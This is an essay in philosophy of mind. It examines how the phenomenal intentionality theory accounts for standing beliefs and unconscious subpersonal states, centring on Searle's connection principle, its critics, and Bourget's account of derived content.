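# Standing Beliefs and Unconscious States in the Phenomenal Intentionality Theory

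## The theory and the states it has trouble explaining

Intentionality is the aboutness of mental states, and has no special connection with doing things intentionally. A thought that grass is green is about grass, and a visual experience of a cup is about a cup. A state's content is what it represents, so the content of the thought is that grass is green. The phenomenal intentionality theory is a family of views on which mental states are about things because of conscious experience. Some states have content simply by being the experiences they are, and all other intentionality comes from those states, directly or indirectly.

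From the late 1970s, most philosophers working on intentionality hoped to explain it by tracking, a causal or informational link between an inner state and a feature of the world, and gave consciousness no particular role. Brian Loar, and Terry Horgan with John Tienson, brought the phrase "phenomenal intentionality" into use in the late 1990s, as Kriegel recounts in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*. He suspects that the idea is much older than the phrase, and that Franz Brentano and his students probably recognised no other kind of intentionality.

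Suppose that someone looks at a red cube. There is something it is like for her to have the experience, and this is its phenomenal character, which is reddish and cube-ish. The experience also represents a red cube. Defenders of the theory think that any experience with this character automatically represents a red cube, even if there is no cube in the room and nobody interprets the experience. They deny that the same reddish feel could have gone with the content green, or with no content at all. The experience has phenomenal intentionality, which is intentionality that a state has purely in virtue of its phenomenal character.

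Philosophers give several reasons for accepting the phenomenal intentionality theory. It seems inconceivable that someone could have a reddish experience without thereby representing redness. A brain in a vat that received from a computer the same signals an ordinary brain gets from the senses would seem to have a matching mental life, although its causal links to the world are quite different. Tracking theories also seem to give the wrong content in some cases. For example, they imply that colour experience is about surface reflectance, not the vivid quality that people see. They also struggle to explain why a thought is about rabbits and not about undetached rabbit parts. Critics contest all of these reasons, and philosophers who find them persuasive still have to account for mental states that involve no experience.

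"Aboutness" is a loose gloss on "intentionality", and the looseness matters here. In *Consciousness and Intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) instead define the term through examples, as whatever feature people notice in their own thoughts and visual experiences and feel tempted to describe with words like "of" and "about". They leave out beliefs that people hold without thinking about them, because nobody can observe such a belief by introspection the way they can observe a passing thought. They call this a terminological choice, which it is, but much depends on it later.

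### Strong, moderate and weak versions

Bourget and Mendelovici also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's overview of the field, *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised 2026), which distinguishes three theses. In these theses, a "phenomenal intentional state" is an intentional state constituted by phenomenal character, like the experience of the red cube.

- Strong: every intentional state is a phenomenal intentional state.
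- Moderate: every intentional state either is a phenomenal intentional state or is grounded, at least in part, in states of that kind.
- Weak: some intentional states are phenomenal intentional states.

"Every" covers only actual states, so a defender can allow that some merely possible creature has intentionality that does not depend on consciousness. The weak thesis allows any number of beliefs whose content has nothing to do with experience. Many philosophers who are not committed to the theory accept the weak thesis, and Bourget and Mendelovici do not count it as a version of the theory. Few philosophers hold the strong thesis, though Katalin Farkas, David Pitt and Mendelovici have each defended a form of it. Most defenders hold the moderate thesis, which has the best claim to be called the phenomenal intentionality theory.

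Nearly all the difficulty in the moderate thesis comes from the words "grounded in". A grounds B when B obtains in virtue of A, and the relation runs only one way. On many views of language, for example, the word "fox" means what it does in virtue of what speakers intend to communicate with it, but their intentions do not get their content from the word. "In part" allows other factors to contribute, such as the wiring of a person's brain or what she is disposed to do.

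The moderate thesis requires more than a close connection between unconscious beliefs and conscious experiences. Suppose a belief regularly causes conscious thoughts about monkeys, but the belief got its content from something other than experience, perhaps from tracking monkeys, and the conscious thoughts got theirs from the belief. The explanation would then run from the unconscious state to the conscious one, and the moderate thesis would be false however close the connection was. A defender therefore has to show that the belief has its content because of the experiences.

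The meaning of "grounding" matters for conscious states too. Pitt and Mendelovici take the experience of a red cube and the representing of a red cube to be the same state. Farkas takes the experience to ground the representing, which makes them two states, since nothing grounds itself. (Kriegel uses "grounding" loosely enough to cover both views.) For an unconscious state, identity seems to be ruled out, because there is apparently no experience for the state to be identical with.

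Defenders often restate the moderate thesis in terms of original and derived intentionality. Bourget (2010), in *Consciousness is underived intentionality*, counts a state as derived when it has its content at least partly in virtue of other intentional states or its relations to them. Intentionality that is not derived is original. In these terms, the moderate thesis is that all original intentionality is phenomenal and any other intentionality ultimately derives from it.

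### The sleeper and a step in early vision

The same paper contains an example that recurs in later work. Bourget writes that he could be deep asleep, with nothing on his mind, and still believe that monkeys like bananas. This belief is a standing state, meaning that he has it whether or not it is active. If he were awake and thinking about what monkeys eat, he would also be in an occurrent state, one that is active at the time. Most of a person's beliefs at any given moment are standing.

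The same point holds for people who are awake. Schiller observes in *Phenomenal Dispositions* that a person still believes that snow is cold while taking a maths test, and even while imagining hot snow. But dreamless sleep is the clearest case, because it involves no background experience that might contain a faint trace of the belief.

Some philosophers call standing beliefs "dispositional", which is likely to mislead. A dispositional state is a tendency to produce occurrent states, and whether standing beliefs are such tendencies is disputed. Mendelovici keeps the two terms apart in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, since some standing states could turn out not to be dispositional.

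The theory also has trouble explaining subpersonal states, which belong to parts of the mind or brain and which the person is never aware of. Early vision involves many of them. The two eyes view a scene from slightly different positions, so the image of a nearby object falls on slightly different places on the two retinas. Cells early in visual processing register the size of this offset, and the visual system uses it to work out how far away the object is. Vision scientists describe these cells as representing the offset. The perceiver sees the depth but does not experience the offset, and she cannot become aware of it by paying attention.

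The sleeper's belief is idle, but if someone wakes him and asks, he will have a conscious thought with the same content. The step in early vision is occurrent, since it happens while the perceiver looks, but she can never bring it to consciousness. An account that appeals to the sleeper's ability to wake up and think the thought may therefore explain his belief but not the step in early vision. Some philosophers treat the two alike. Voltolini (2024), in *Being an Experience as the Mark of the Mental*, holds that what makes a state mental is primarily that it is an experience, and he accepts the consequence that neither the standing belief nor the subpersonal state is mental.

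The natural way to check whether the sleeper believes that monkeys like bananas is to wake him and ask. Mendelovici worries that this is like opening a refrigerator to find out whether the light stays on when the door is shut. Opening the door turns the light on, so seeing it on is no evidence that it was on before. Similarly, introspection reveals only the occurrent belief, not the standing one. Asking the sleeper about monkeys prompts an occurrent thought that they like bananas, and we would expect this even if he had no such belief until he looked for it.

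Mendelovici argues that the case for standing beliefs has to rest on something besides introspection, but she does not conclude that people lack them. Stratman (2021), in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, a review of Mendelovici's book of the same name, gives the example of a parent who has to pick up a daughter from school at three. For most of the day the parent isn't thinking about the pickup, yet the belief guides what the parent does, and other people would cite it to explain the parent's behaviour. This is a good reason to think that something persists through the day, but a weaker reason to think that it has content in the way a conscious thought does, because a reliable tendency to remember the school run at the right moments would guide the parent just as well.

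The refrigerator worry does not apply to the cells in early vision, because the evidence for them comes from experiments rather than introspection. The doubt in their case is whether "represent" means the same in vision science as it does in talk about seeing a red cube.

### Three claims that do not fit together

The difficulty for the theory comes from three claims, each of which has something going for it:

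1. All intentionality comes from experience.
2. Standing states and subpersonal states involve no experience.
3. Standing states and subpersonal states have intentionality.

Claim 1 summarizes the theory. Claim 2 seems plainly true, since there is nothing it is like for someone in dreamless sleep to believe something about monkeys, or for anyone to register an offset between two retinal images. Claim 3 fits how people ordinarily talk about beliefs and how cognitive scientists talk about the brain.

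Whether the three are strictly inconsistent depends on what "comes from" means. If a state's intentionality has to come from experience belonging to that very state, as the strong thesis holds, they cannot all be true. On the moderate thesis they might all be true, because the sleeper's belief might get its content from experiences he has at other times, or even from someone else's. But this only helps if somebody can explain how such experiences give the belief its content, and Mendelovici and Bourget grant that it is unclear how a standing belief relates to consciousness at all.

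A critic can drop claim 1. Piccinini (2023), in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, calls the theory a nonstarter as a general account "for the obvious reason that much intentionality is unconscious", and would explain unconscious representation first, adding consciousness only where it is needed. Mendelovici and Bourget replied in the comments under Piccinini's post that the representation brain scientists study may be a different thing from the aboutness people notice in their own thoughts. The two could turn out to be the same, but showing that they are would take an argument. This reply seems right about the cells in early vision but less persuasive about the sleeper, whose belief appears to have exactly the same content as the thought he would have on waking.

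Defenders of the theory keep claim 1 in some form, and they have three strategies for doing so.

Eliminativists give up claim 3 by denying either that the troublesome states have intentionality or that they exist at all. A blunt eliminativist says that there are no standing beliefs. On the milder and more common view, which Galen Strawson, Pitt and Mendelovici hold in different forms, the sleeper has a tendency to think that monkeys like bananas, and this tendency does much of what we expect a belief to do but has no intentionality. An eliminativist can likewise agree with vision scientists that the cells track the offset and help the perceiver to see depth, and deny only that this amounts to intentionality. Stratman objects that the parent's belief about the school run would then repeatedly gain and lose its intentionality throughout the day.

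Inflationists give up claim 2. They hold that the troublesome state has phenomenal character, and so has its own phenomenal intentionality. Apparently nobody has defended this view of standing beliefs, and it is hard to see how one would. For subpersonal states, the view is less strange than it sounds. Bourget, Pitt and Sam Coleman all take seriously the idea that a brain might have experiences that its owner cannot notice, just as one cannot notice another person's. Mendelovici and Bourget think this might be true of some subpersonal states but doubt that it is true of all, since cognitive scientists posit so many kinds, with so many contents.

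Derivativists accept claims 2 and 3 and read claim 1 in the moderate way. On their view, the sleeper's belief involves no experience but is still about monkeys, because it derives its content from states that do involve experience, much as words derive theirs from speakers. Defenders of the strong thesis cannot take this option, so they have to choose between eliminativism and inflationism for each kind of state. A philosopher can use different strategies for different kinds of state, and several do.

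In the sleeper's case, the disagreement between eliminativism and derivativism may be partly verbal, as Bourget and Mendelovici concede in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most people on both sides agree that he is disposed to have certain conscious thoughts, but they disagree about whether that disposition counts as an intentional state. If we count standing beliefs from the start among the things that "intentionality" names, the milder sort of eliminativism probably becomes a sort of derivativism, without anyone changing their beliefs about the sleeper. Stratman suspects that leaving standing beliefs off the list prejudges the question.

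The dispute is not entirely verbal, though, because a derivativist, unlike an eliminativist, has to explain how the sleeper's belief comes to be about monkeys because of experiences he is not having. To explain this connection, John Searle appeals to the capacity of a state to become conscious; Bourget to several kinds of link between mental states; Loar, Horgan and Tienson, and Adam Pautz to a wider network around experience; and Kriegel to the judgments of an ideal interpreter. Anyone who thinks the cells in early vision also have derived content needs a connection that extends to states the perceiver will never be conscious of.

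## Searle: unconscious states as capacities to become conscious

John Searle holds that the sleeper believes that monkeys like bananas because something in his brain can cause a conscious thought that they do. Searle defends this view in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) as part of his broader connection principle, according to which every unconscious intentional state is in principle accessible to consciousness. His argument, an earlier version of which he published in 1990, starts from a feature he finds in every belief, desire and perception, which he calls aspectual shape.

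### Aspectual shape

According to Searle, we always think about or perceive a thing under some aspects and not others. A state's aspectual shape is the way it presents its object. A man can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, and anyone who sees a car sees it from a certain side, as having a certain shape and colour. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that Hesperus (the evening star) and Phosphorus (the morning star) are both the planet Venus can believe that the bright object in the sky is Phosphorus without believing that it is Hesperus.

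The sleeper's belief also has an aspectual shape. Bananas are the fruit of plants in the genus *Musa*, but if he has never heard of *Musa*, he believes that monkeys like bananas without believing that they like the fruit of *Musa* plants.

Searle adds that the aspect has to matter to the person. From his own point of view, the thirsty man wants water and not H2O. This is easy to understand for a conscious thought, because the aspect is how the thinker is thinking of the thing. It is much less clear how an aspect could matter to someone who isn't thinking of anything.

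### From aspectual shape to the connection principle

Searle says that his argument is not a simple deduction from axioms, and he numbers the steps only to make them easier to follow. The book has seven:

1. Some things have intentionality literally, and others we merely describe as if they had it. We can say that water flowing downhill is trying to find the easiest way to the bottom, but the water isn't trying to do anything. Only literal intentionality, which Searle calls "intrinsic", is mental.
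2. Unconscious beliefs and desires have intrinsic intentionality. To say that a sleeping man believes something is not a metaphor, and if it were, his belief could not explain anything he does.
3. All intrinsic intentional states, conscious or unconscious, have aspectual shape.
4. No description of a person's behaviour or neurons, in those terms alone, fully captures an aspectual shape.
5. While a mental state is unconscious, there is nothing to it except neurophysiology.
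6. Steps 3, 4 and 5 seem to contradict one another. Searle's solution is that an unconscious state keeps its aspectual shape only in the sense that it is a possible conscious thought or experience.
7. An unconscious intentional state is therefore a feature of the brain that has the capacity to cause conscious thoughts with that aspectual shape.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Searle first points out that anyone who looks for water is also looking for H2O, so the search itself can't determine that he wants one and not the other. Asking him doesn't help, since we would still need to know what he means by "water" and "H2O". As for neurons, Searle imagines a perfect science of the brain and a "brain-o-scope" that shows a scientist that someone wants water but not H2O. The scientist would still be inferring the desire from the neurons through some law connecting them, and a description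 of the neurons would not be a description of the desire. Searle nevertheless accepts that neurophysiological facts are always causally sufficient for mental facts, a concession that critics have emphasized.

Searle also considers a zombie, a creature that behaves as we do but has no experience. He borrows an argument from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that a speaker's verbal behaviour cannot settle whether a word means "rabbit" or "stage in the life history of a rabbit". Searle concludes that there would be no fact about which of these a zombie meant, and hence that its states would have no aspectual shape and no intentionality. This is a strong argument about behaviour, but Quine's argument does not show that the processes inside a zombie's head would also leave the meaning open. Searle therefore has to rely on what he says about the brain-o-scope.

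### Two readings of the principle

"In principle accessible to consciousness" can mean two things. On an introspective reading, the unconscious state could itself become conscious, and the person would then be aware of a state he already had. On a dispositional reading, the unconscious state is a condition of the brain that can cause conscious thoughts, which are separate states. Searle's wording in step 6, where the unconscious state is a possible conscious thought, suggests the introspective reading, but step 7 is plainly dispositional.

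The argument supports only the dispositional reading. If there is nothing in the sleeper except neurophysiology, and no aspectual shape exists at the level of neurons, then he has only a brain that can produce a thought with such a shape, not a ready-made thought that could become conscious with its shape intact. Searle accepts that this gives him a dispositional account of the unconscious. He finds this ironic, because philosophers introduced dispositional accounts of the mind to avoid appealing to consciousness. He compares beliefs to bleach and poison. To call a liquid bleach is to say what it can do, and it is still bleach when the bottle is closed.

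On Searle's view, the sleeper really does believe that monkeys like bananas. His belief consists of whatever in his brain would, under the right circumstances, cause him to think so consciously. It is about bananas rather than *Musa* fruit because the conscious thought would represent them as bananas. Mendelovici's refrigerator worry does little to undermine this view, since Searle doesn't need the light to be on while the door is shut, only to be able to come on when the door opens.

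In the terms of the phenomenal intentionality theory, this makes the belief's content derived. Searle's word "intrinsic" can obscure this, but he uses it to contrast literal intentionality with the as-if kind, and a state could be literally about bananas and still get that content from something else.

The sleeper presumably also believes that monkeys don't like gravel, but he may never consciously think it. If the belief gets its content from that conscious thought, its content may come from a thought that nobody ever has. Searle can accept this because he treats the belief as a capacity, and a capacity can exist without being exercised, just as bleach can still whiten clothes if nobody ever opens the bottle. But a defender of the moderate thesis who wants to ground the belief in actual experiences will need to say more than Searle does.

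The account covers some states that the person cannot bring to mind. Searle describes a man told under hypnosis to crawl on the floor after the trance ends. The man later does so and explains that he may have lost his watch there. On Searle's view, he has an unconscious intention to obey the hypnotist because his brain is in a state that can give rise to the corresponding conscious thoughts. Repression or brain damage might block this capacity without removing it. Searle calls such states "shallow unconscious" and contrasts them with "deep unconscious" states, which are inaccessible even in principle. He holds that no deep unconscious state has intentionality.

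The principle therefore rules out the unconscious rules and representations that cognitive scientists posit to explain language and vision, if the person could not become conscious of them even in principle. Searle would replace them with neurophysiological mechanisms and their functions, a proposal that Martin Davies and others have resisted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies Searle as a derivativist about standing beliefs and an eliminativist about most of the unconscious states that cognitive science posits.

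### What "could be conscious" means

Much depends on what "capable" and "in principle" mean in Searle's connection principle. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?* (1994), argue that Searle never found a version of the principle that is both plausible and in conflict with what cognitive scientists believe. They test several versions by applying them to the hypothesis that all English learners unconsciously accept a technical rule about noun phrases.

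If the principle requires only that we can conceive of the learner's state being conscious, linguists can accept it, because they claim that the learning is unconscious, not that conscious learning is inconceivable. Requiring that the laws of nature permit the state to be conscious may not help either. Fodor and Lepore imagine a pill that makes all the mental processes involved in language open to introspection. With the pill, anyone could find out the rules of English by asking a speaker, but this would not refute linguists' theories. Requiring only that some state with the same content can be conscious is also too weak, because linguists themselves consciously think about the rule.

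Fodor and Lepore conclude that the principle has to be about particular states: the learner's unconscious state must itself be one that could, given the laws of nature, have been conscious. They argue that this version is implausible. A state is a belief, and not a doubt or a wish, at least partly because of what it causes. Becoming conscious changes what a state causes, so it might make the state a different kind of state, and then it would no longer be the same state.

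Fodor and Lepore's example is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in this state guess the word's first letter, number of syllables and stress pattern better than chance. On one standard explanation, the mind holds a representation of each word with a level of activation, and the word comes to mind when that level crosses a threshold. Representations below the threshold behave very differently from those above it. So perhaps no event of having a word on the tip of one's tongue could have been an event of remembering it, just as perhaps no whisper could have been a shout. Fodor and Lepore don't claim to know whether this is so. They claim only that Searle's principle shouldn't depend on the answer, and they admit that their objection is technical.

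The objection is good against the introspective reading but seems to miss the dispositional one, which doesn't require any state to survive the change. If the sleeper's brain state causes a conscious thought about monkeys, it doesn't matter whether the two are the same state. The dispositional reading is still strong enough to be interesting. A linguist's conscious thought about noun phrases comes from reading and research, and not, or not in the right way, from the state that has guided her speech since childhood. Searle replied to Fodor and Lepore in *The connection principle and the ontology of the unconscious* (1994), and step 7 of the book already lets him answer them this way. In *The Quality of Thought*, Pitt (2024) suspects that Fodor and Lepore's difficulty comes less from obscurity in Searle than from a lack of sympathy with the idea that intentionality is a matter of experience.

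But their pill raises a problem that the dispositional reading doesn't solve. Searle considers people who have exactly the brain configuration that goes with wanting water, and who look for water, but whose brains are built so that they can never become conscious of the desire. He replies that the configuration can still cause the conscious desire but something is blocking it. Suppose someone invents the pill, and English speakers who take it become aware of the rules they follow. If the capacity was there all along but blocked, the rules of grammar are only shallow unconscious, and the principle doesn't exclude them. If it wasn't there, Searle needs a way to distinguish a blocked capacity from a missing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consciousness and intentionality lists this worry, that the requirement of potential consciousness is either too easy or too hard to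 satisfy, among the standard problems for Searle.

Searle might say that a state has the capacity if states of the same type do cause conscious thoughts in some actual people. The blocked desire for water would then qualify, and the rules of grammar would not, unless someone invented a pill that let them cause conscious thoughts in some people. It would also mean that whether a man wants water depends partly on what happens in other people's minds, which is an odd result for a view about what is intrinsic to him. The sleeper is an easier case, because nothing is blocked and he need only wake up. Whether being able to have the thought is enough for belief is a separate question, and there are well-known counterexamples.

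### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

The next worry is that aspectual shape presupposes consciousness. Searle explains it in terms of how things are from the agent's point of view. If this means a conscious point of view, then step 3 already ties every unconscious belief to consciousness, and the remaining steps add little. If it means something weaker, such as whatever makes a person respond to "water" and not to "H2O", it is no longer obvious that a sleeping man's brain couldn't supply it. Van Gulick (1995) rejected the argument in *Why the connection argument doesn't work*, and Searle replied in the same issue.

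Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, makes the charge against the 1990 argument precise. Searle needs the claim that the sleeper's neurophysiology is not enough by itself to give his belief an aspectual shape, since otherwise there would be no reason to appeal to consciousness. Ludwig asks what "enough" means in this claim.

Searle's claim that neurons are not enough to give an unconscious belief its aspectual shape could mean that they are not logically sufficient, so that a description of the neurons would not entail the shape. Ludwig is willing to grant this. But the neurons could still be causally sufficient, and then a sleeper's brain would give his belief its aspectual shape unaided, just as a waking brain does for a conscious thought. So Searle must mean that the neurons are not causally sufficient. If he means this about neurons in general,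 he contradicts his own concession that they are causally sufficient for all mental facts, including conscious ones. If he means it only about the neurons involved in unconscious states, he is assuming the point at issue, because his opponents think those neurons are sufficient.

Ludwig seems to be right about this. According to step 4, we can't translate talk of aspects into talk of neurons. That is as true of waking thoughts as of a sleeper's beliefs, so it gives no reason to treat the sleeper differently. One can feel that there is a difference, as Ludwig admits he does, because the aspectual shape of a conscious thought is apparent to the thinker and the shape of a sleeper's belief is apparent to nobody. But this looks like a reason to doubt that the belief has a shape, and Searle can't accept that doubt without giving up step 2.

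There is another gap between steps 5 and 6. Even if the belief has to get its shape from something besides the sleeper's present neurophysiology, it doesn't follow that this must be a capacity to cause conscious thoughts. Ludwig suggests that Searle has no other candidate in mind, and worries that this is a failure of imagination. Fodor and Lepore ask why the extra ingredient shouldn't be relative humidity or the time of day. Consciousness is a better candidate than either, since conscious thoughts have aspectual shapes and the belief could get its shape from theirs. But the belief could be related to conscious states in ways other than having the power to cause them, and other derivativists have proposed several. At most, then, the argument favours derivativism in general, not Searle's version.

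Ludwig accepts the connection principle and thinks Searle asked the right kind of question, but about the wrong feature of unconscious states. Ludwig would ask what makes such a state belong to one person rather than another. According to the encyclopedia entry, his later answer is that it belongs to a person only if it is a disposition to produce conscious states in that person. This avoids the problem with aspectual shape. It explains who has the belief that monkeys like bananas, but it doesn't explain, at least not directly, why that belief is about monkeys.

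### Whether the sleeper's belief has an aspectual shape at all

Pitt argues that even if we grant every step of Searle's argument, the resulting view is incoherent. On this view, unconscious intentional states must have aspectual shape, yet while they are unconscious they are nothing but neurons, which have none. Searle thinks that his appeal to causal capacities removes the apparent contradiction. Pitt replies that a capacity to cause something with an aspectual shape is not itself an aspectual shape.

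Pitt asks whether the shape of an unconscious state is the same property as the shape of a conscious one. If the two are the same, Searle has identified a property with the disposition to bring it about, which is like identifying a glass's fragility with its breaking. If they are different, the difference either prevents the unconscious state from being intentional or it doesn't. If it does, there are no unconscious intentional states. If it doesn't, Pitt argues, a state can be fully intentional whatever its relation to consciousness, and the connection principle is false.

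Others had noticed part of this problem. In *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, a comment on the 1990 argument, Schröder objected that being conscious preserves a state's aspectual shape but being only potentially conscious does not. *Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) argues that Searle tacitly admits that unconscious states lack the aspectual shape they would need to play a part in psychological explanation.

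The last part of Pitt's dilemma is weaker than the rest. The word "fox" really has a meaning, but it doesn't follow that it could have had one without speakers. Similarly, a derivativist can say that the sleeper's belief has an aspectual shape, but one of a different sort from a conscious thought's, and only because of the conscious thought the belief would cause. Pitt rejects this because he thinks derived intentionality isn't intentionality at all, but the dilemma doesn't establish that.

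Searle himself may be unable to give this answer. He wants unconscious beliefs to have aspectual shape in the full sense, because he thinks they explain what people do. A parent may leave work in time for the school run without thinking about it. On Searle's account, a brain state causes the parent to leave, and what makes that state about the daughter is its power to cause a conscious thought about her, which it may not do on this occasion. It is hard to see how the state's being about the daughter helps cause the parent to leave. Prata (2022) presses this point in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, arguing that if aspectual shape does not exist in objective phenomena, there can be no unconscious mental causation.

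Searle's remarks about pain make his position even harder to distinguish from eliminativism. Some people with chronic back pain sleep soundly until their condition wakes them. Searle finds it slightly more natural to say that the pain continued while they slept than that it began when they woke, but he thinks the choice makes no substantive difference, since the facts about the brain and its capacities are the same either way. He says the same of the dispute between Freudians and their opponents over whether unconscious mental states really exist. If that dispute is only about words, then the question whether the sleeper has a belief with content or merely a brain that can produce one seems to be only about words too. According to step 2, however, it is a question of literal fact, and without step 2 the argument has no unconscious aspectual shape to explain.

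## Bourget: content derived from other mental states

For Searle, an unconscious belief gets its content only from the conscious thought it can cause. Bourget allows several sources, including states in other people's minds. In the 2010 paper that introduced the sleeper, Bourget argues that the underived intentional states, those that need not depend on any others, are exactly the conscious experiences.

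This claim has two parts. The first is that every possible experience is an underived intentional state. Bourget assumes that experiences are intentional. To show that they are underived, he imagines a being that pops into existence, has the experience of white one gets from a computer screen, and vanishes a split second later. It seems that the being could have this experience without any other mental state for it to depend on. The second part, which matters for the sleeper, is that every possible intentional state that is not an experience is derived. This goes further than the moderate thesis, which covers only actual states, but it is weaker in another way, because it allows a state to derive from intentional states that are not experiences.

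### Four ways to derive content

Bourget describes four ways in which a mental state might derive its content, without claiming that there are no others.

The first is deference. A child learning to speak says, "the barrister wasn't nice to daddy". She has only a poor idea of what a barrister is, but she plausibly believes something about a barrister. If so, part of her belief's content comes from the conventions of English, and so ultimately from the minds of other speakers.

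A state can also derive its content by composition. Experiencing redness while believing that it is Tuesday is arguably a single complex state, and it is about something only because its parts are.

Bourget uses the sleeper to illustrate derivation through dispositions. We would not say that he believes that monkeys like bananas unless he were disposed to think so, with a certain conviction, when suitably prompted. Bourget concludes that the sleeper counts as believing it at least partly in virtue of this disposition.

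The last is matching. Many philosophers think a thought about water has two contents. Its narrow content depends only on the thinker's brain and is something like "the watery stuff around here". Its wide content also depends on the environment and is H2O, because H2O fits that description. On this view, the thought is about H2O partly in virtue of a thought about watery stuff.

In dispositional derivation, the sleeper's belief depends on thoughts that he himself would have, while deference connects a believer to people she may never have met. The two combine when the child falls asleep, because her belief about the barrister then depends on a thought she is disposed to have, and that thought gets part of its content from other speakers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Bourget derives standing beliefs from occurrent thoughts, which may themselves be derived. This is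 the main difference between his treatment and Searle's.

Bourget's remarks about the sleeper don't yet show that the sleeper's belief is derived. Perhaps we would not credit him with the belief unless he had the disposition. But we also would not say that someone has a fever unless an accurate thermometer would give a high reading, and she does not have the fever in virtue of what the thermometer would show. The disposition might likewise be a result of the belief. Bourget needs a reason to think that the belief instead depends on the disposition, and he gives a general argument that it does.

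### Why a belief needs other mental states

The argument has two premises:

1. Every possible underived intentional state is either an attitude or an experience.
2. Every possible attitude is derived.

So every possible underived intentional state is an experience. Attitudes here are states such as believing, wanting, fearing or wondering.

Premise 2 rests on what Bourget calls minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state's causal role makes it a belief, including what produces it and how it interacts with other states. Minimal functionalism is the much weaker claim that a state's relations to other intentional states are part of what makes it a belief or any other attitude.

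Bourget supports this claim by comparing attitudes with experiences. A stick half immersed in water looks bent, but someone who sees it need not believe that it is bent, or want it to be. A belief therefore requires something in addition to the experience. Bourget argues that behavioural dispositions are not enough, because different sets of attitudes can produce the same behaviour. For example, a zookeeper might give the monkeys bananas because she believes they like them and wants to please them, or because she believes they hate them and wants to annoy them. The addition must therefore involve other mental states. Perhaps a believer has to be disposed to feel a certain conviction, or to form other attitudes that fit with the belief, or perhaps either would do.

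Some functionalists might object that they define belief in neutral terms, as a pattern of causes and effects, and that such a pattern doesn't depend on anything mental. Bourget replies that if the pattern includes states that are intentional on the functionalist's own theory, then the belief depends on intentional states, however we describe them.

Premise 2 is plausible as a claim about what makes a state a belief, but it is less clear that it explains what makes the belief about monkeys. Suppose that a structure in the sleeper's brain is about monkeys because it tracks them, and that it counts as a belief and not a wish because of how it interacts with his other states. His believing would then depend on other intentional states, as Bourget's definition requires, but the content of his belief would come from tracking. Bourget can reply that the structure would not be an intentional state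 at all until it had the right role, since otherwise it would be neither an attitude nor an experience. But this reply relies on premise 1, so the argument depends on that premise more than it first appears to.

Bourget tests premise 1 by trying to imagine Void, a being that has intentional states but cannot have any attitudes or experiences, such as beliefs, desires, fears or pains. He finds that he can't imagine such a being, any more than he can imagine someone walking without causing anything to move. He points out that even when people talk loosely about the minds of simple systems, they mention attitudes or experiences, saying that computers believe things, immune systems want things and flowers sense things.

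Two kinds of state might look like exceptions. Doubting something that one is currently experiencing is a composite of an attitude and an experience, so it is derived. For Bourget, entertaining a possibility without believing it is a process that involves other states. If we count this process as a state, it is derived too.

Void is good evidence about how we think of whole creatures, but the difficult cases are parts of creatures. When vision scientists say that cells in early vision represent something, they do not mean that the cells believe or feel anything. Bourget admits that his argument does not cover such states and deals with them separately, partly by asking whether a mouse's early visual system would have intentional states if someone kept it working outside the mouse. A philosopher who thinks that tracking gives the cells their content can say the same about the structure behind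 the sleeper's belief, and will not be persuaded by the failure to imagine Void.

### From other mental states to experience

Even if both premises are true, they establish only what Bourget calls the weak derivation thesis, that every intentional state that is not an experience derives from some other intentional state. The phenomenal intentionality theory needs the strong derivation thesis, that every such state derives from experience.

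We can get from the weak thesis to the strong one by tracing a state's content back to its source. If the sleeper's belief derives from a state that is not an experience, then by the weak thesis that state derives from another, and so on. The chain either reaches an experience, goes on forever, or runs in a circle. Bourget thinks it natural to suppose that derived states ultimately derive from underived ones, and if they do, the strong thesis follows.

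An endless chain of derivation seems implausible in a finite mind. A circle is a more serious worry, because minimal functionalism seems to lead to one. If the belief that the stick is bent depends partly on a disposition to form other attitudes that fit with it, those attitudes may in turn depend on the belief. Bourget grants that attitudes come only in large packages. A functionalist could then say that the attitudes in a package support one another and that no experience is needed.

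But it is hard to see how such a circle could give anything content. A dictionary defines every word using other words in the same dictionary, so a reader who knew none of them could not learn from it what any of them meant. This favours the strong thesis, though it doesn't show that the outside source must be experience. A tracking theorist would agree that content has to enter the package from outside, but would say that it enters through causal links to monkeys and sticks. To exclude this, Bourget again needs premise 1, which implies that no state other than an experience has content from tracking alone.

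### Bob, who has never seen colour

The strong thesis faces an objection from blindness. People blind from birth can think and talk about colours, but they lack the colour experiences from which such thoughts would seem to derive. Bourget accepts that they have colour thoughts, and suggests that these get their content through deference, matching or both.

Bourget cites Knut Nordby, who could not see colours at all but knew the physics of colour and the physiology of colour vision thoroughly. Nordby reported that this knowledge did not help him understand what colours are really like. Bourget believes him, because Bourget's own best way of getting a clear idea of a colour is to look at a sample or imagine one.

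To show what is different about such thoughts, Bourget tells a story about Bob, who has been blind from birth. A cosmic accident permanently inverts the colours of all objects and puts Bob to sleep for several weeks. Meanwhile, an international convention inverts the meanings of colour words, so that people can again truly call ripe bananas "yellow". Bob never learns of either change. Years later, he and Alice, who can see, argue about the walls of his mother's dining room, which used to be pale green and are now pink. Bob thinks he remembers someone calling them "pink", and says that they are. Alice says that they are "pale green", which is now the word for pink.

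Alice seems to be right and Bob wrong. If the convention had never met, Bob would have been right to call the walls "pink". So what Bob thinks depends on what other people have agreed their words mean, even though he doesn't know about the agreement.

Chris has normal sight and also sleeps through the convention. During a long experiment, he then wears contact lenses that make everything look black and white, so he doesn't notice the changes either. He too says the walls are "pink", while Alice says they are "pale green". Here we would say that Chris isn't wrong, because he and Alice both think the walls are pink and are using different words for it. Bourget's explanation is that Chris can imagine pink, so his thought doesn't need the word to connect it with the colour, whereas Bob knows only that colours have certain names and that certain things have those colours.

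The contrast supports the claim that Bob's colour thoughts are derived, though it does not settle how. They may derive by matching, if Bob thinks of pink as the colour that people call "pink", or they may get their content directly from the conventions and from sighted people's colour thoughts. In either case, they do not derive from any state of his own with the same content. When Bob is asleep, he still believes that grass is green. On Bourget's account, this belief derives from a thought Bob would have if he were awake, which itself derives at least partly from facts about other speakers.

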